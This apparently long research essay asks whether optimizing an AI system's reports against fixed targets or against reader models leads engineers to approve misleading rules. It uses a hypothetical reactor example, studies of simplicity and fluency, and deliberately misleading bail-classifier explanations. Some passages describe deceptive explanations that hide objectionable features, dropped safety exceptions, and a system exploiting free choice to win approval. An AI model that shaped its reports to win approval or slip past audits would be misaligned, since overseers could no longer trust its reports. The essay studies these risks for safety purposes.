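Suppose again that a search finds 100 wrong rules for the reactor. Half are short and half are long, and the engineers would accept 40% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, or 30 in all. A target that penalizes length gives high scores to 30 of the short rules and 10 of the long ones. Among rules of the same length, the scores don't depend on how convincing the rules are. Of these 40 high-scoring rules, the engineers accept 12 short ones and 2 long ones, or 14 in all. The false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 35%, although nobody gave the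 system any information about the engineers.

With the same numbers, the damage has an upper limit. If the length penalty were so heavy that only short rules were selected, the rate would reach 40% but go no higher, because length is the only convincing feature that the target selects for. A search against a reader model could exceed 40% by picking the most convincing of the short rules. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much more readily real readers accept something short and clear.

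### A preference for one cause

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with purple spots and sore "minttels". One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That choice is sensible if the three diseases are equally common, because catching two is then less likely than catching one.

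Lombrozo then gave 144 other students the number of aliens with each disease, out of a population of 750. In the most lopsided version, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If aliens catch the diseases independently, the chance of having both of the common ones is

$$\frac{610}{750} \times \frac{620}{750} \approx 0.67$$

compared with $50/750 \approx 0.07$ for the single disease. The pair is ten times as likely, yet 39% of the students still chose the single disease. Only 18 students saw this version, but the figure was 41% in a later experiment, where 27 people watched individual cases go by on a screen instead of reading totals.

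Across versions, the students behaved as if the simpler explanation started with an advantage of about four to one, then adjusted for the numbers roughly as they should have. Most could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required it. In the screen experiment, the choice also seems to have affected people's memory of the evidence. When the pair was twice as likely, those who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. Those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was just under 7%.

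With a fixed target, readers' preference for simpler explanations could cause simplicity to be counted twice. A length penalty already favors simpler descriptions, and Lombrozo lists minimum description length among the formal methods that do so for good statistical reasons. Suppose the system is reporting on the cause of a fault, and the evidence and the length penalty together make a one-cause diagnosis and a two-cause diagnosis equally likely. An engineer who then favors the simpler diagnosis by a further four to one will be 80% sure of it.

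Counting causes is different from counting bits, though, and the preference for simplicity varies with how causes and effects are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred the simple one in cases like Treda's, where two causes would explain two separate effects. The preference was modest when two causes would jointly produce one effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

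The preference for simple explanations is fairly easy to correct. In Lombrozo's last experiment, the pair of diseases was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, and students were also told how many aliens had both. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who had to work out that number themselves. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much smaller effect, if any, and 46% still chose the single disease.

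### Easy reading

Ease of reading can affect a decision even when the content is identical. Song and Schwarz, in *If it's easy to read, it's easy to do*, describe an experiment by Novemsky and colleagues in which people read about two cordless phones and could either choose one or put off the choice. When the font was easy to read, 17% put off the choice, compared with 41% when it was difficult.

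This partly supports the hopeful claim, which relies on engineers sending back reports they find hard to follow. But it also means that an easy report removes a reason for delay, whether or not the report is right. If engineers tend to order more simulations when they feel unsure, they will order fewer for a rule that is easy to read.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission encourages companies to use plain English in the reports they must publish for investors. In an experiment, Rennekamp (2012), in *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability*, found that small investors reacted more strongly to more readable disclosures, raising their valuations more when the news was good and lowering them more when it was bad. Rennekamp's explanation is that people unconsciously treat ease of reading as a sign that they can rely on the text. When investors were told that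 disclosures vary in readability, those with the more readable version made their valuations less extreme.

The reaction to bad news shows that readability strengthens readers' response to what a report contains, whether or not it favors the writer. Engineers would probably take a clearly written warning about high concentrations more seriously than a murky one. But if a readable report leaves the warning out, readers will rely more heavily on an incomplete account.

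Readers of a simple report may also consult other sources less. In an experiment with 203 people by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp, investors who received a less readable disclosure relied more on outside information, whereas a readable one may have made them less inclined to use it (American Accounting Association release, 2017). For an engineer, outside information includes old plant logs, hand calculations and a colleague's doubts, all of which could reveal what a report omits.

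*The seductions of clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, offers a general account of why this happens. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need a signal that they have investigated a matter enough. Nguyen argues that the feeling of clarity serves as that signal. It is usually a reasonable one, because things do become easier to think about once a person understands them. But people can feel that clarity without understanding. Somebody who makes a system of beliefs seem clearer than it is can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find its flaws.

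Nguyen is concerned with hostile manipulators, who can aim for as much clarity as they like. A length penalty isn't aimed at clarity, and produces it only when the shortest rule is also familiar. Otherwise, the result is something like the opaque report C. But the weakness Nguyen describes is in the reader, and a report can trigger it without anyone intending it to.

### Seeing the formula and missing the error

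If clarity makes people stop inquiring too soon, they should be worse at catching errors in a model they can see and understand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested something close to this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with help from a model. Each participant's model had either two inputs or eight, and some participants could see its formula while others saw only its predictions. The groups saw the same predictions for almost every apartment, so they differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

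The smaller formula, about as simple as a useful model can be, added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed starting amount. People who saw it were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow the model's predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

The formula overvalues bathrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula prices $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first experiment, people who had a model guessed too high compared with people who had none. Those who could see the formula corrected the error less than those who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used prices closer to the US median.

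The number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people caught the error, so these results don't show that short formulas are more misleading than long ones. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula did worst on the other measures. They were bad at predicting its output, strayed further from it on ordinary apartments and made less accurate estimates. Seeing a formula of either length hampered people on the odd apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula's numbers drew attention away from the apartment.

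Their other two experiments support that explanation. In the third, people estimated every price before learning there would be a model, which made them look at each apartment first. Seeing the formula then no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned for people who got no extra help, but essentially vanished for those who saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

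Engineers who read a rule selected by $T_{\text{fixed}}$ are in the same position as the participants who could see the formula. The participants were members of the public, and an engineer may notice an odd reading sooner than they noticed a third bathroom. Still, the result shows a limit of testing whether engineers can predict what a rule will do. The people who saw the two-input formula would have passed such a test more easily than anyone else, yet they still followed its mistaken prediction too closely.

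### A rule list that left out race

A report can agree with the truth almost everywhere and still hide what matters most about it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) demonstrated this with a bail classifier, built from the records of about 32,000 defendants, that labels each defendant "risky" or "not risky". They deliberately made the classifier objectionable. It applies one set of rules to African American defendants and another to everyone else, and one rule also uses gender.

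They then searched for explanations of the classifier, which were other rule lists that imitate its decisions. The search rewarded fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation and the classifier agree. It also rewarded simplicity, using fixed measures such as the number of conditions and the overlap between rules. So far this resembles a domain check minus a penalty for length.

But Lakkaraju and Bastani also used a survey of 47 law students to steer the search toward some features and away from others. The students said which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail decision should use and which it should ignore. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include past jailings and past failures to appear in court. Later, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy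 it.

| What the student saw | Uses race and gender | Uses past jailings and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

According to the paper, students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier after reading the third explanation as after seeing the classifier itself. The percentages are rough because each group had about ten students, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

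Even perfect fidelity would not have prevented this, as Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a small example. Let $x_1$ be a feature that users want a classifier to use and $x_2$ one that they object to, and suppose the two are always equal. The classifier $B$ answers yes when $x_2$ is at least zero, and the explanation $E$ answers yes when $x_1$ is:

$$B = \mathbb{1}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad E = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \ge 0], \qquad x_1 = x_2$$

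The explanation's predictions match the classifier's in every case, so it has perfect fidelity. But it is based on the wrong feature, so it misleads a user who trusts the classifier because of it.

A second theorem covers features that are only partly correlated. Let $\delta$ be the share of cases in which the best available explanation disagrees with the classifier. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the share in which the best classifier without the objectionable features disagrees with the original one. Finally, let $\epsilon_A$ be the extra disagreement that comes from explaining this cleaner classifier in acceptable terms only. Then an explanation exists that looks acceptable and disagrees with the original classifier in at most

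$$\delta + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

of the cases. The proof replaces the original classifier with the cleaner one, explains that, and then compares the explanation with the original again. Each switch between the two classifiers adds at most $\epsilon_R$. If the three quantities are 1%, 2% and 1%, the total is 6%, so anyone who accepts explanations with 94% fidelity could be misled.

These theorems prove that misleading explanations exist, but they don't show that optimizing for a fixed target would select one. In the example with two equal features, the honest and misleading explanations have the same fidelity and length, so a target made of those two measures scores them equally, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which one people read.

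A search that rewarded fidelity and penalized length would have avoided the problem in the bail experiment. The classifier, as printed in the paper, contains 12 conditions, while the misleading explanation that 88% of students trusted contains 26. The classifier is also perfectly faithful to itself, so such a search would have ranked it above the explanation on both counts. The misleading explanation was chosen because of the students' survey, which served as a small reader model. The study is therefore closer to Li and Yin's manipulated feature weights than to an experiment on fixed targets.

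None of the three explanations was chosen for fidelity and simplicity alone. The researchers steered all of them toward or away from particular features, so the results can't show how often an unsteered search would have left out race. It might do so more often with a realistic classifier. This one was already a short rule list, but many classifiers are neural networks with no short exact description. Any brief explanation of a network has to approximate it, and the shortest approximation could easily replace race with a correlated feature that readers find more acceptable.

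The students also reported only what they would do, which can differ from what people actually do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. The participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time, and they could change their answers. Half of them also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. People who got these baseless explanations reported more trust in the AI, but fewer of them followed its suggestions. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the contrast is tentative, but it is a reason to measure whether engineers run a rule as well as whether they call it trustworthy.

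### The missing exception

Optimizing for a fixed target can produce a misleading report, even without a survey of readers, if it removes something that the domain check never tests. Suppose the reactor search finds a rule that runs the coolant at maximum flow when the temperature is above 350 degrees and at minimum flow otherwise. At concentrations above 0.9, the reaction heats up so fast that waiting for 350 degrees is too late. A safe version therefore needs an exception that sets the coolant to maximum flow whenever the concentration is above 0.9.

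The thermostat rule uses five primitives ("if", "temperature", "greater than", "maximum flow" and "minimum flow") and one constant. At 6 bits per primitive and about 10.5 per constant, it takes about 40 bits. The exception adds four primitives and another constant, or about 35 bits. The version without the exception is a new report, D, unrelated to the D in the retraining example. Both versions keep the simulated reactor an average of 1 degree from the desired temperature, because the simulation covers only concentrations from 0.1 to 0.9, where the exception never applies.

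| Report | Length | Predicted approval | Fixed-vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a rule in ten familiar symbols | 60 bits | 0.70 | −1.60 |
| B, the same rule plus "safe" | 66 bits | 0.85 | −1.66 |
| C, four symbols and two unexplained constants | 45 bits | 0.20 | −1.45 |
| D, the thermostat rule | 40 bits | 0.75 | −1.40 |
| D with its exception | 75 bits | 0.80 | −1.75 |

D has the best fixed-vocabulary score of the five reports, and the only safe report has the worst. D is also easy to read. If the predictions are right, 15 engineers in 20 would approve it, compared with 4 in 20 for C and 17 in 20 for B, a frozen reader model's choice. The fixed target seemed much safer than the reader model when C was the winner, but with D available, the difference is only two engineers in 20.

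The predicted approvals are invented, but they account for a point in favor of reader models. Engineers who have seen a reactor overheat may look for an exception and approve a report more readily when they find one. A reader model trained on their verdicts would score a report higher for including the exception, even though the simulation would not. Here the increase is too small, because B, which also fails above 0.9, still has the higher predicted approval. With slightly different numbers, only the learned target would select the safe report.

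Little in D would alert an engineer to a problem, because every word is familiar and every statement is true of the simulation. The engineer could notice the omission only by thinking of high concentrations unprompted. The people pricing apartments tended to skip that kind of step once they had a formula in front of them.

### How far the damage goes

D misleads its readers without manipulating them, since the search dropped the exception only to save 35 bits. Omitting statements only to save bits also limits the damage, because a search under $T_{\text{fixed}}$ has nothing left to omit once it has removed every statement that the simulation doesn't reward. More searching under $T_{\text{reader}}$, however, can keep finding omissions that engineers are less likely to notice.

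A wider domain check would remove D if it gives the dangerous cases enough weight. Suppose the designers add some runs above 0.9, where D is off by 20 degrees on average and the version with the exception is off by 1. If these runs make up 5% of the total, D's average error rises to 1.95 degrees and its score falls to −2.35, below the −1.75 of the version with the exception. But if they make up 1%, D's average error is 1.19 degrees, and it still wins with a score of −1.59.

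In general, the exception survives only if

$$f \times 19 > 0.35$$

where $f$ is the share of runs above 0.9, 19 is the number of degrees that the exception saves in each of them, and 0.35 is the price of 35 bits. The break-even share is just under 2%. A danger that is rarer than that in the test runs gets priced out of the report, even though the simulation has found it. Designers can avoid this by disqualifying any rule that lets the temperature pass a safe limit in any run. No saving in length can then pay for a dangerous omission, at least among the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

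Removing the length penalty would be a poor alternative, because longer reports can also mislead. The misleading bail explanation was more than twice as long as the true one, and people had the most trouble overall with the longest visible formula for apartment prices. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed more than 200 people explanations of an AI's answers, some written to make wrong answers convincing. People trusted those almost as much as honest explanations of right answers. The most effective ones combined authoritative evidence, such as citations or statistics, with a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning people expect in the subject.

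A length penalty tends to strip out citations and statistics, true or false, but a fixed vocabulary keeps the neutral tone. A list of 64 technical primitives can't express flattery or sympathy, so every report sounds like an expert's. Fan and colleagues found that people were most vulnerable on hard tasks and in subjects that depend on facts, such as medicine, and less so in mathematics and law. A reactor report probably falls somewhere in between, since engineers can check its formula by calculation but must largely trust its account of the plant.

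The reader studies suggest a safeguard that is easier than building a better simulation. Students mostly stopped choosing the unlikely diagnosis when they saw how many aliens had both diseases, and people did better on the odd apartment when a message told them it was odd. The designers of the reactor system could print the range of tested conditions on every report, outside the part that counts toward length, and have the control room display a warning whenever the concentration passes 0.9. The search could not save bits by removing either one. But such a warning can cover only quantities that the simulation includes. If the rule depends on a valve that has begun to stick, and the simulation omits that valve, the display will not warn about it.

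## Does a human-written vocabulary contain a model of its readers?

People wrote the 64 primitives for other people, even though the fixed target includes no explicit reference to a reader. The list will reflect what engineers know and worry about, and perhaps what they like to hear. If the list reflects enough of this, scoring a report by its length indirectly scores it by how engineers will react.

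A vocabulary that people write once probably contains a crude model of what readers can understand and very little about what persuades them. It can come to contain more information about readers if people keep revising it to suit them.

### How much the choice of language matters

One theorem seems to make the choice of vocabulary unimportant. Let $K_A(y)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that prints the text $y$. By the invariance theorem, any two general-purpose programming languages $A$ and $B$ have a constant $c$ such that, for every text,

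$$|K_A(y) - K_B(y)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in $A$ that runs programs written in $B$. Placing it in front of the shortest $B$ program for $y$ gives an $A$ program that prints $y$, so $K_A(y)$ exceeds $K_B(y)$ by at most about the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction.

For a text of a million bits, the constant hardly matters. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrey Kolmogorov, one of three people who independently proved the theorem in the 1960s, expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. But the reactor reports are only 40 to 75 bits long, so a difference of hundreds of bits could reverse any comparison between two of them. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald warns that the theorem has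 little bearing on small samples, where the hypothesis selected may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

The theorem doesn't cover the engineers' list, because 64 primitives for writing formulas are not a general-purpose language. A programmer whose language lacks a tangent function can define one once and reuse it. The engineers' list has no way to define new functions, so each tangent in a rule adds the extra 18 bits again, and no constant limits the total added length.

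A much smaller gap can determine which rule is used in the plant. Suppose the engineers replace a primitive that nobody uses with a new one, "guard", which means "maximum flow whenever the concentration is above 0.9". The safe version of the thermostat rule needs exactly this exception. When 1% of the simulated runs go above 0.9, the scores are as follows.

| Thermostat rule | Length | Average error | Score |
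|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exception | 40 bits | 1.19 degrees | −1.59 |
| With the exception spelled out | 75 bits | 1 degree | −1.75 |
| With the exception as "guard" | 46 bits | 1 degree | −1.46 |

Optimization selects the dangerous rule under the old vocabulary but not under the new one. Both vocabularies can express the safe rule, and the length of its description differs by only 29 bits between them. An engineer who had seen a reactor overheat would be the most likely person to suggest the added word, so the list now contains some useful information about engineers' concerns.

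People could also choose primitives for worse reasons. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to alter a general-purpose language so that a very short program prints a chosen text. *LT^2C^2* (2013) likewise points out that for any given sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence is as simple as possible. A plant manager who wanted the dangerous rule to be chosen could make the whole rule a single 6-bit primitive.

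### A length penalty can hide a reader model

So far, every primitive has taken 6 bits to encode. Designers can instead give each primitive its own code length, which allows the vocabulary to contain much more information about readers.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains the idea with a race between eight horses. Naming the winner takes 3 bits if every horse has a code of the same length. But suppose the favorite wins half the races and each of the four weakest horses wins one in 64. A code that spends 1 bit on the favorite and 6 on each of the weakest needs only 2 bits on average. In general, the best length for an outcome with probability $p$ is

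$$L = -\log_2 p$$

The formula works for any probabilities, including ones from a reader model. Reports A, B and C had predicted approvals of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 1.75, turns them into probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11. The corresponding lengths are 1.3, 1.0 and 3.1 bits before rounding to whole bits, so B now has the shortest description. Designers could fix these lengths before the search begins and truthfully say they were penalizing description length, but the penalty would rank the reports exactly as the reader model does.

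Designers are unlikely to do this by accident with whole reports, but they could do something similar with words. They might reasonably give common words shorter codes, and estimate how common each word is from the plant's old reports. The code lengths would then reflect how engineers write. If the designers counted only approved reports, the lengths would also reflect some of what engineers approve. A word that makes up an eighth of the approved text would take 3 bits, and one that makes up a thousandth would take about 10. The search would then favor the vocabulary of approved reports, even if that vocabulary had nothing to do with why the rules worked.

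### What readers understand and what they like

Ordinary vocabularies contain a good deal of information about what readers can understand, which is less dangerous than information about what persuades them. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) showed that a concept's description length predicts how hard people find it, even though the calculation uses no data about people.

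Participants looked at drawings of amoebas that differed in up to four ways, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. They briefly saw which ones belonged to an invented species and then sorted the amoebas themselves. Feldman defined a concept's length as the number of times features appear in its shortest definition, using only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" shortens to "large", so its length is 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened, so its length is 4.

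Across 41 types of concept, people made more mistakes as description length increased. Length and one other factor, whether the smaller group of amoebas was labeled as the species, together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. A concept and its opposite have the same length, yet people did better when the label went to the smaller group. So length does model the reader, but incompletely. Fass and Feldman (2002) later found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that description length also accounted well for how people learn a wider range of categories, including very irregular ones.

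These predictions depend on the choice of "and", "or" and "not". If the language had a single word for "one or the other but not both", then "red or square, but not both" would be as short as "red or square". Logicians can also build every such definition from one operation, "not both", though the results are long and hard to read. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this dependence to infer which primitive operations best explained people's answers.

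The researchers recruited 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Participants guessed which shapes in a set of colored shapes were wudsy, and saw the right answers after each set. The word stood for one of 108 concepts, from "circle" to "the same shape as exactly one other blue object". The researchers built simulated learners with a bias toward short definitions, each with a different list of primitives. They fitted a weight to each primitive using participants' guesses on one sequence of sets, and tested the learner on participants' guesses on another.

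For the simpler concepts, the best list had "and", "or", "not", "implies" and "if and only if". It explained 88% of the variation in people's answers to the second sequence, compared with 84% for "not both" alone. With the same primitives but no preference for short definitions, the figure was 77%. The data weren't enough to tell the best few lists apart, and the researchers had written all the candidate lists by hand.

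This method produces a vocabulary that models how its readers generalize from examples, but none of the 27 numbers the researchers fitted for the best list represents flattery or trust. A reactor vocabulary built this way would make natural rules short and awkward ones long, so engineers would get fewer reports like C.

A human-written vocabulary would also build in some of its readers' mistakes. When the true concept is "circle and not blue", a simulated learner first settles on "circle" and adds the exception only after seeing more examples. Piantadosi and colleagues found that people and simulated learners tended to make mistakes on the same items. A length penalty drops exceptions that the domain check rarely tests, and people seem inclined to overlook exceptions they rarely see. A more natural vocabulary may therefore make the target and its readers more likely to miss the same exceptions.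 However, the participants were inferring rules from examples, and an engineer reading a finished report may be more careful.

Words can also reassure or worry readers. Suppose the reactor can let gas out through a valve when the pressure rises. If the list contains "relief", a report can name this step in 6 bits. Calling it "release untreated gas" takes three primitives, or 18 bits, so the length penalty favors the milder wording by 12 bits. The search has no information about which wording engineers find more comfortable, but the people who wrote the list do. If they included "relief" because it is the standard term, any false comfort is an accident. If they included it because "release" had worried earlier readers, the target favors the milder wording because it reassured those readers, just as the frozen reader model favored "safe".

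### From a list to a reader model

No sharp line separates a vocabulary from a reader model, but we can estimate how much information about readers can get into each. We can measure this as mutual information, the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Bédard shows that processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. If test readers' reactions affect a vocabulary only through the choice between ten drafts, that choice can carry at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about those reactions, and no search can recover more than that from the finished list.

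| Design | How readers' reactions get in | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 64 words written once, from 1,000 candidates | Through what the writers already believe about readers | About 340 bits, most of them probably about reactors |
| The best of ten draft lists after a trial | Through the choice of draft, on top of the writers' beliefs | 3.3 more bits |
| A list with 27 fitted numbers, each stored in 10 bits | Through the numbers | 270 more bits |
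| A reader model trained on 3,000 yes-or-no verdicts | Through every verdict | 3,000 bits |

Bits measure the amount of information, not how much harm it can do. Very few bits would be enough to record that engineers rarely check a report containing the word "safe". Wen and colleagues based a two-test reward on a pilot study. The reward contained very little information about evaluators, but training on it still made wrong programs harder to catch.

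A single word can also bring in a model of the reader. For example, Hewitt and colleagues used preference data to teach a language model words for human ideas of length and diversity. For the reactor, engineers might add "smooth" to the list and train a network to recognize the coolant settings they call smooth. The word would take 6 bits like any other, but every rule that used it would depend on a record of engineers' preferences.

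Even a list that nobody has tested on readers offers clues about them. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls these implicit human models, and notes that even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. For the reactor, a primitive called "alarm" shows that the plant has operators who respond to alarms, and the tested range of 0.1 to 0.9 shows which conditions its engineers think about. Under $T_{\text{fixed}}$, a system gains nothing by working out such things. Whether designers should try to withhold these clues from a system that might use them anyway is a separate dispute.

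### Judgment as an independent audit

The main reason to keep reactions out of the target is that engineers need their own judgment to check the result. *Thoughts on Human Models* illustrates this with a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The developers test it on data from imaginary cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the system worked without a model of people, a design that looks good probably is good, because there was little else to make it look that way. If the system used such a model, it may have produced a design that only looks good, since that is easier than producing a good one. The essay compares this to an exam, which is a poor test of students who studied past papers instead of the subject.

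Bayes' rule shows how much is at stake. Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to engineers. Let $q$ be the false acceptance rate. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{looks good}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times q}$$

If $q$ is 5%, an output that looks good is good with probability 0.67. If $q$ is 80%, the probability falls to 0.11, so when the engineers approve an output, they have learned almost nothing about whether it is good.

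The fixed target doesn't guarantee a low $q$. In an earlier example, the length penalty raised $q$ from 30% to 35%, and the probability fell from 0.25 to 0.22. A search aimed at approval could cause a much larger drop, but both probabilities are poor, and the engineers would want a better audit whichever target they used.

There is also a respectable case for training on the audit. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that such training changes two things, the share of outputs that are good and the usefulness of the test, and that a gain in the first can outweigh a loss in the second. Its argument uses the odds form of Bayes' rule:

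$$\text{odds of good after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})} \times \text{odds of good before}$$

Passing the audit multiplies the odds that an output is good by 18 when $q$ is 5%, but by only 1.125 when $q$ is 80%. A reader model that pushed $q$ to 80% would therefore have to raise the share of good outputs from 10% to 64% to match the result of the untouched audit. Optimizing for predicted approval alone is unlikely to produce such a large increase. It is more plausible when the target also includes correctness, as it did for Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover.

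### Rejecting reports and drawing again

Engineers' reactions still affect the process when they are left out of the target, because engineers decide which reports to use. This outer-loop selection can apply much weaker pressure than training on approval, though it may look like a slower version of it.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why with an example in which only 10% of AI systems are aligned, meaning that they have the aims their developers intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned systems and 10% of the others. If developers train a system to pass, a misaligned one will probably learn to pass while staying misaligned, so the chance that the result is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead discard each system that fails and build another from a different idea, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. The post compares this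 to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers until one can translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but someone who puts the sentence on a poster beforehand will get a person who looked it up.

In the same way, engineers can read reports one at a time and use the first that looks good. With $q$ at 5%, they read about seven on average. The one they accept is good with probability 0.67, however many they rejected before it, because rejecting a report doesn't change what the next one contains.

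This reasoning assumes that the engineers know how often the system writes good reports. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that successive attempts usually have a lot in common, so each failure makes it less likely that the rest are good. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that 10% or 1% of the system's reports are good. If the first report looks good, it is good with probability 0.51. If they reject 20 reports and the next one looks good, the probability is only 0.31, because so many rejections make it likely that the system's rate is 1%. Retrying has not made the audit less accurate, but the engineers should trust a positive verdict less.

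They can select harder by reading $n$ reports and keeping the one they like best. The result differs from the system's usual output by at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Researchers commonly treated the right-hand side as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. For 1,000 reports, the limit is 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits, and for a million it is only 18.5 bits. The true shift can be far smaller. For example, if a system writes just two different reports, equally often, choosing among any number of its reports can shift its output by at most 1 bit.

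A shift of 8.5 bits is enough to do damage if the system already writes deceptive reports fairly often. Suppose one report in 1,000 is wrong but more appealing than all the others. Engineers who pick their favorite of 1,000 will choose such a report 63% of the time. If only one in a million is like that, they will choose one about 0.1% of the time, since picking the best of $n$ can make a report at most $n$ times as likely as before. Training has no comparable limit, because each round changes the system that writes the next batch, so reports it once almost never wrote can become typical.

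### Revising the vocabulary

Outer-loop selection becomes more like training when each choice affects the next set of options, as happens when engineers repeatedly revise the vocabulary. Suppose that every month they try ten small changes to the list and keep the one that produces the reports their colleagues approve most readily. By the same formula, each choice shifts the list by at most 2 bits. Each month's changes start from the list the engineers kept the month before, so the limits add up to about 24 bits after a year.

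By then, the engineers will have compared only 120 versions. If they had written all 120 at the start and picked the best, the limit would have been 5.5 bits. To allow a 24-bit shift in a single choice, they would need about 55 million versions. These figures are upper limits, and a year of sensible revisions might fall far short of them, but they show that repeated revision can allow a much larger shift than the number of versions suggests.

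Reports that contain the word "guard" remind readers that the reactor can overheat, so they draw questions and take longer to approve. If somebody notices at a monthly review that reports get approved faster when the list lacks "guard", the engineers could easily drop the word. Encoding the exception would then take 35 bits again instead of 6, and the search would go back to choosing the thermostat rule without the exception. The search's score would still not include readers' reactions, but the engineers would have optimized for those reactions by revising the list.

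This is more worrying the more closely each revision follows the last set of reactions. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that developers normally use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, and so can overfit to the test, but it says this causes far less trouble in practice than training on the test directly. A vocabulary that engineers revise once, after a trial with a few colleagues, probably carries little risk. Adjusting it every month for approval is more like slowly retraining a model of its readers.

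Engineers could instead keep the changes that help colleagues predict what a rule will do. The list would then drift toward what people understand, and "guard" would probably stay on it, since it makes a rule's behavior at high concentrations easier to predict. They could also do all their testing on early drafts and then freeze the list. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes a similar suggestion, which is to use a good test on throwaway attempts to learn which ideas to abandon.

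They could also give the final audit to engineers whose reactions never influenced the list. This protects against the original test readers' habits, such as a dislike of one term. It protects less against weaknesses that most engineers share, because a vocabulary that has adapted to those weaknesses in the test readers will have adapted to them in the auditors too.

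## What if the system already understands people or has aims of its own?

Even if engineers keep readers' reactions out of both the vocabulary and the score, the system may still contain a great deal of knowledge about readers. If its designers started from a language model trained on human writing, that model learned from advertising copy and courtroom speeches as well as chemistry texts. Training on $T_{\text{fixed}}$ neither rewards nor erases that knowledge.

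The formal test described earlier checks for incentive, meaning whether influencing a reader would raise the score. To manipulate anyone, a system also needs the ability, which takes knowledge of people and enough room in its reports to use it. It might also have a motive, meaning a settled tendency to choose outputs for the sake of some result, whether or not that result raises the score. A fixed target removes one incentive but doesn't change what the system knows. Its effect on motives is hard to predict, because training rewards what a system does, and several different aims can produce the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a video-game agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin, but which learned to run to the right instead.

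Suppose the reactor system has acquired the aim of getting its reports approved. Adding the word "safe" still carries a penalty of 0.06, so training discourages it. But if 1,000 rules of equal length control the simulated reactor equally well, they receive the same score, which leaves the system about 10 bits of free choice ($\log_2 1000$) over which one to report. Mitrai's search for decision trees would break such a tie arbitrarily. A system with that aim and some knowledge of engineers could choose the rule that looks most familiar to them.

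### Does knowing people bring a system close to manipulating them?

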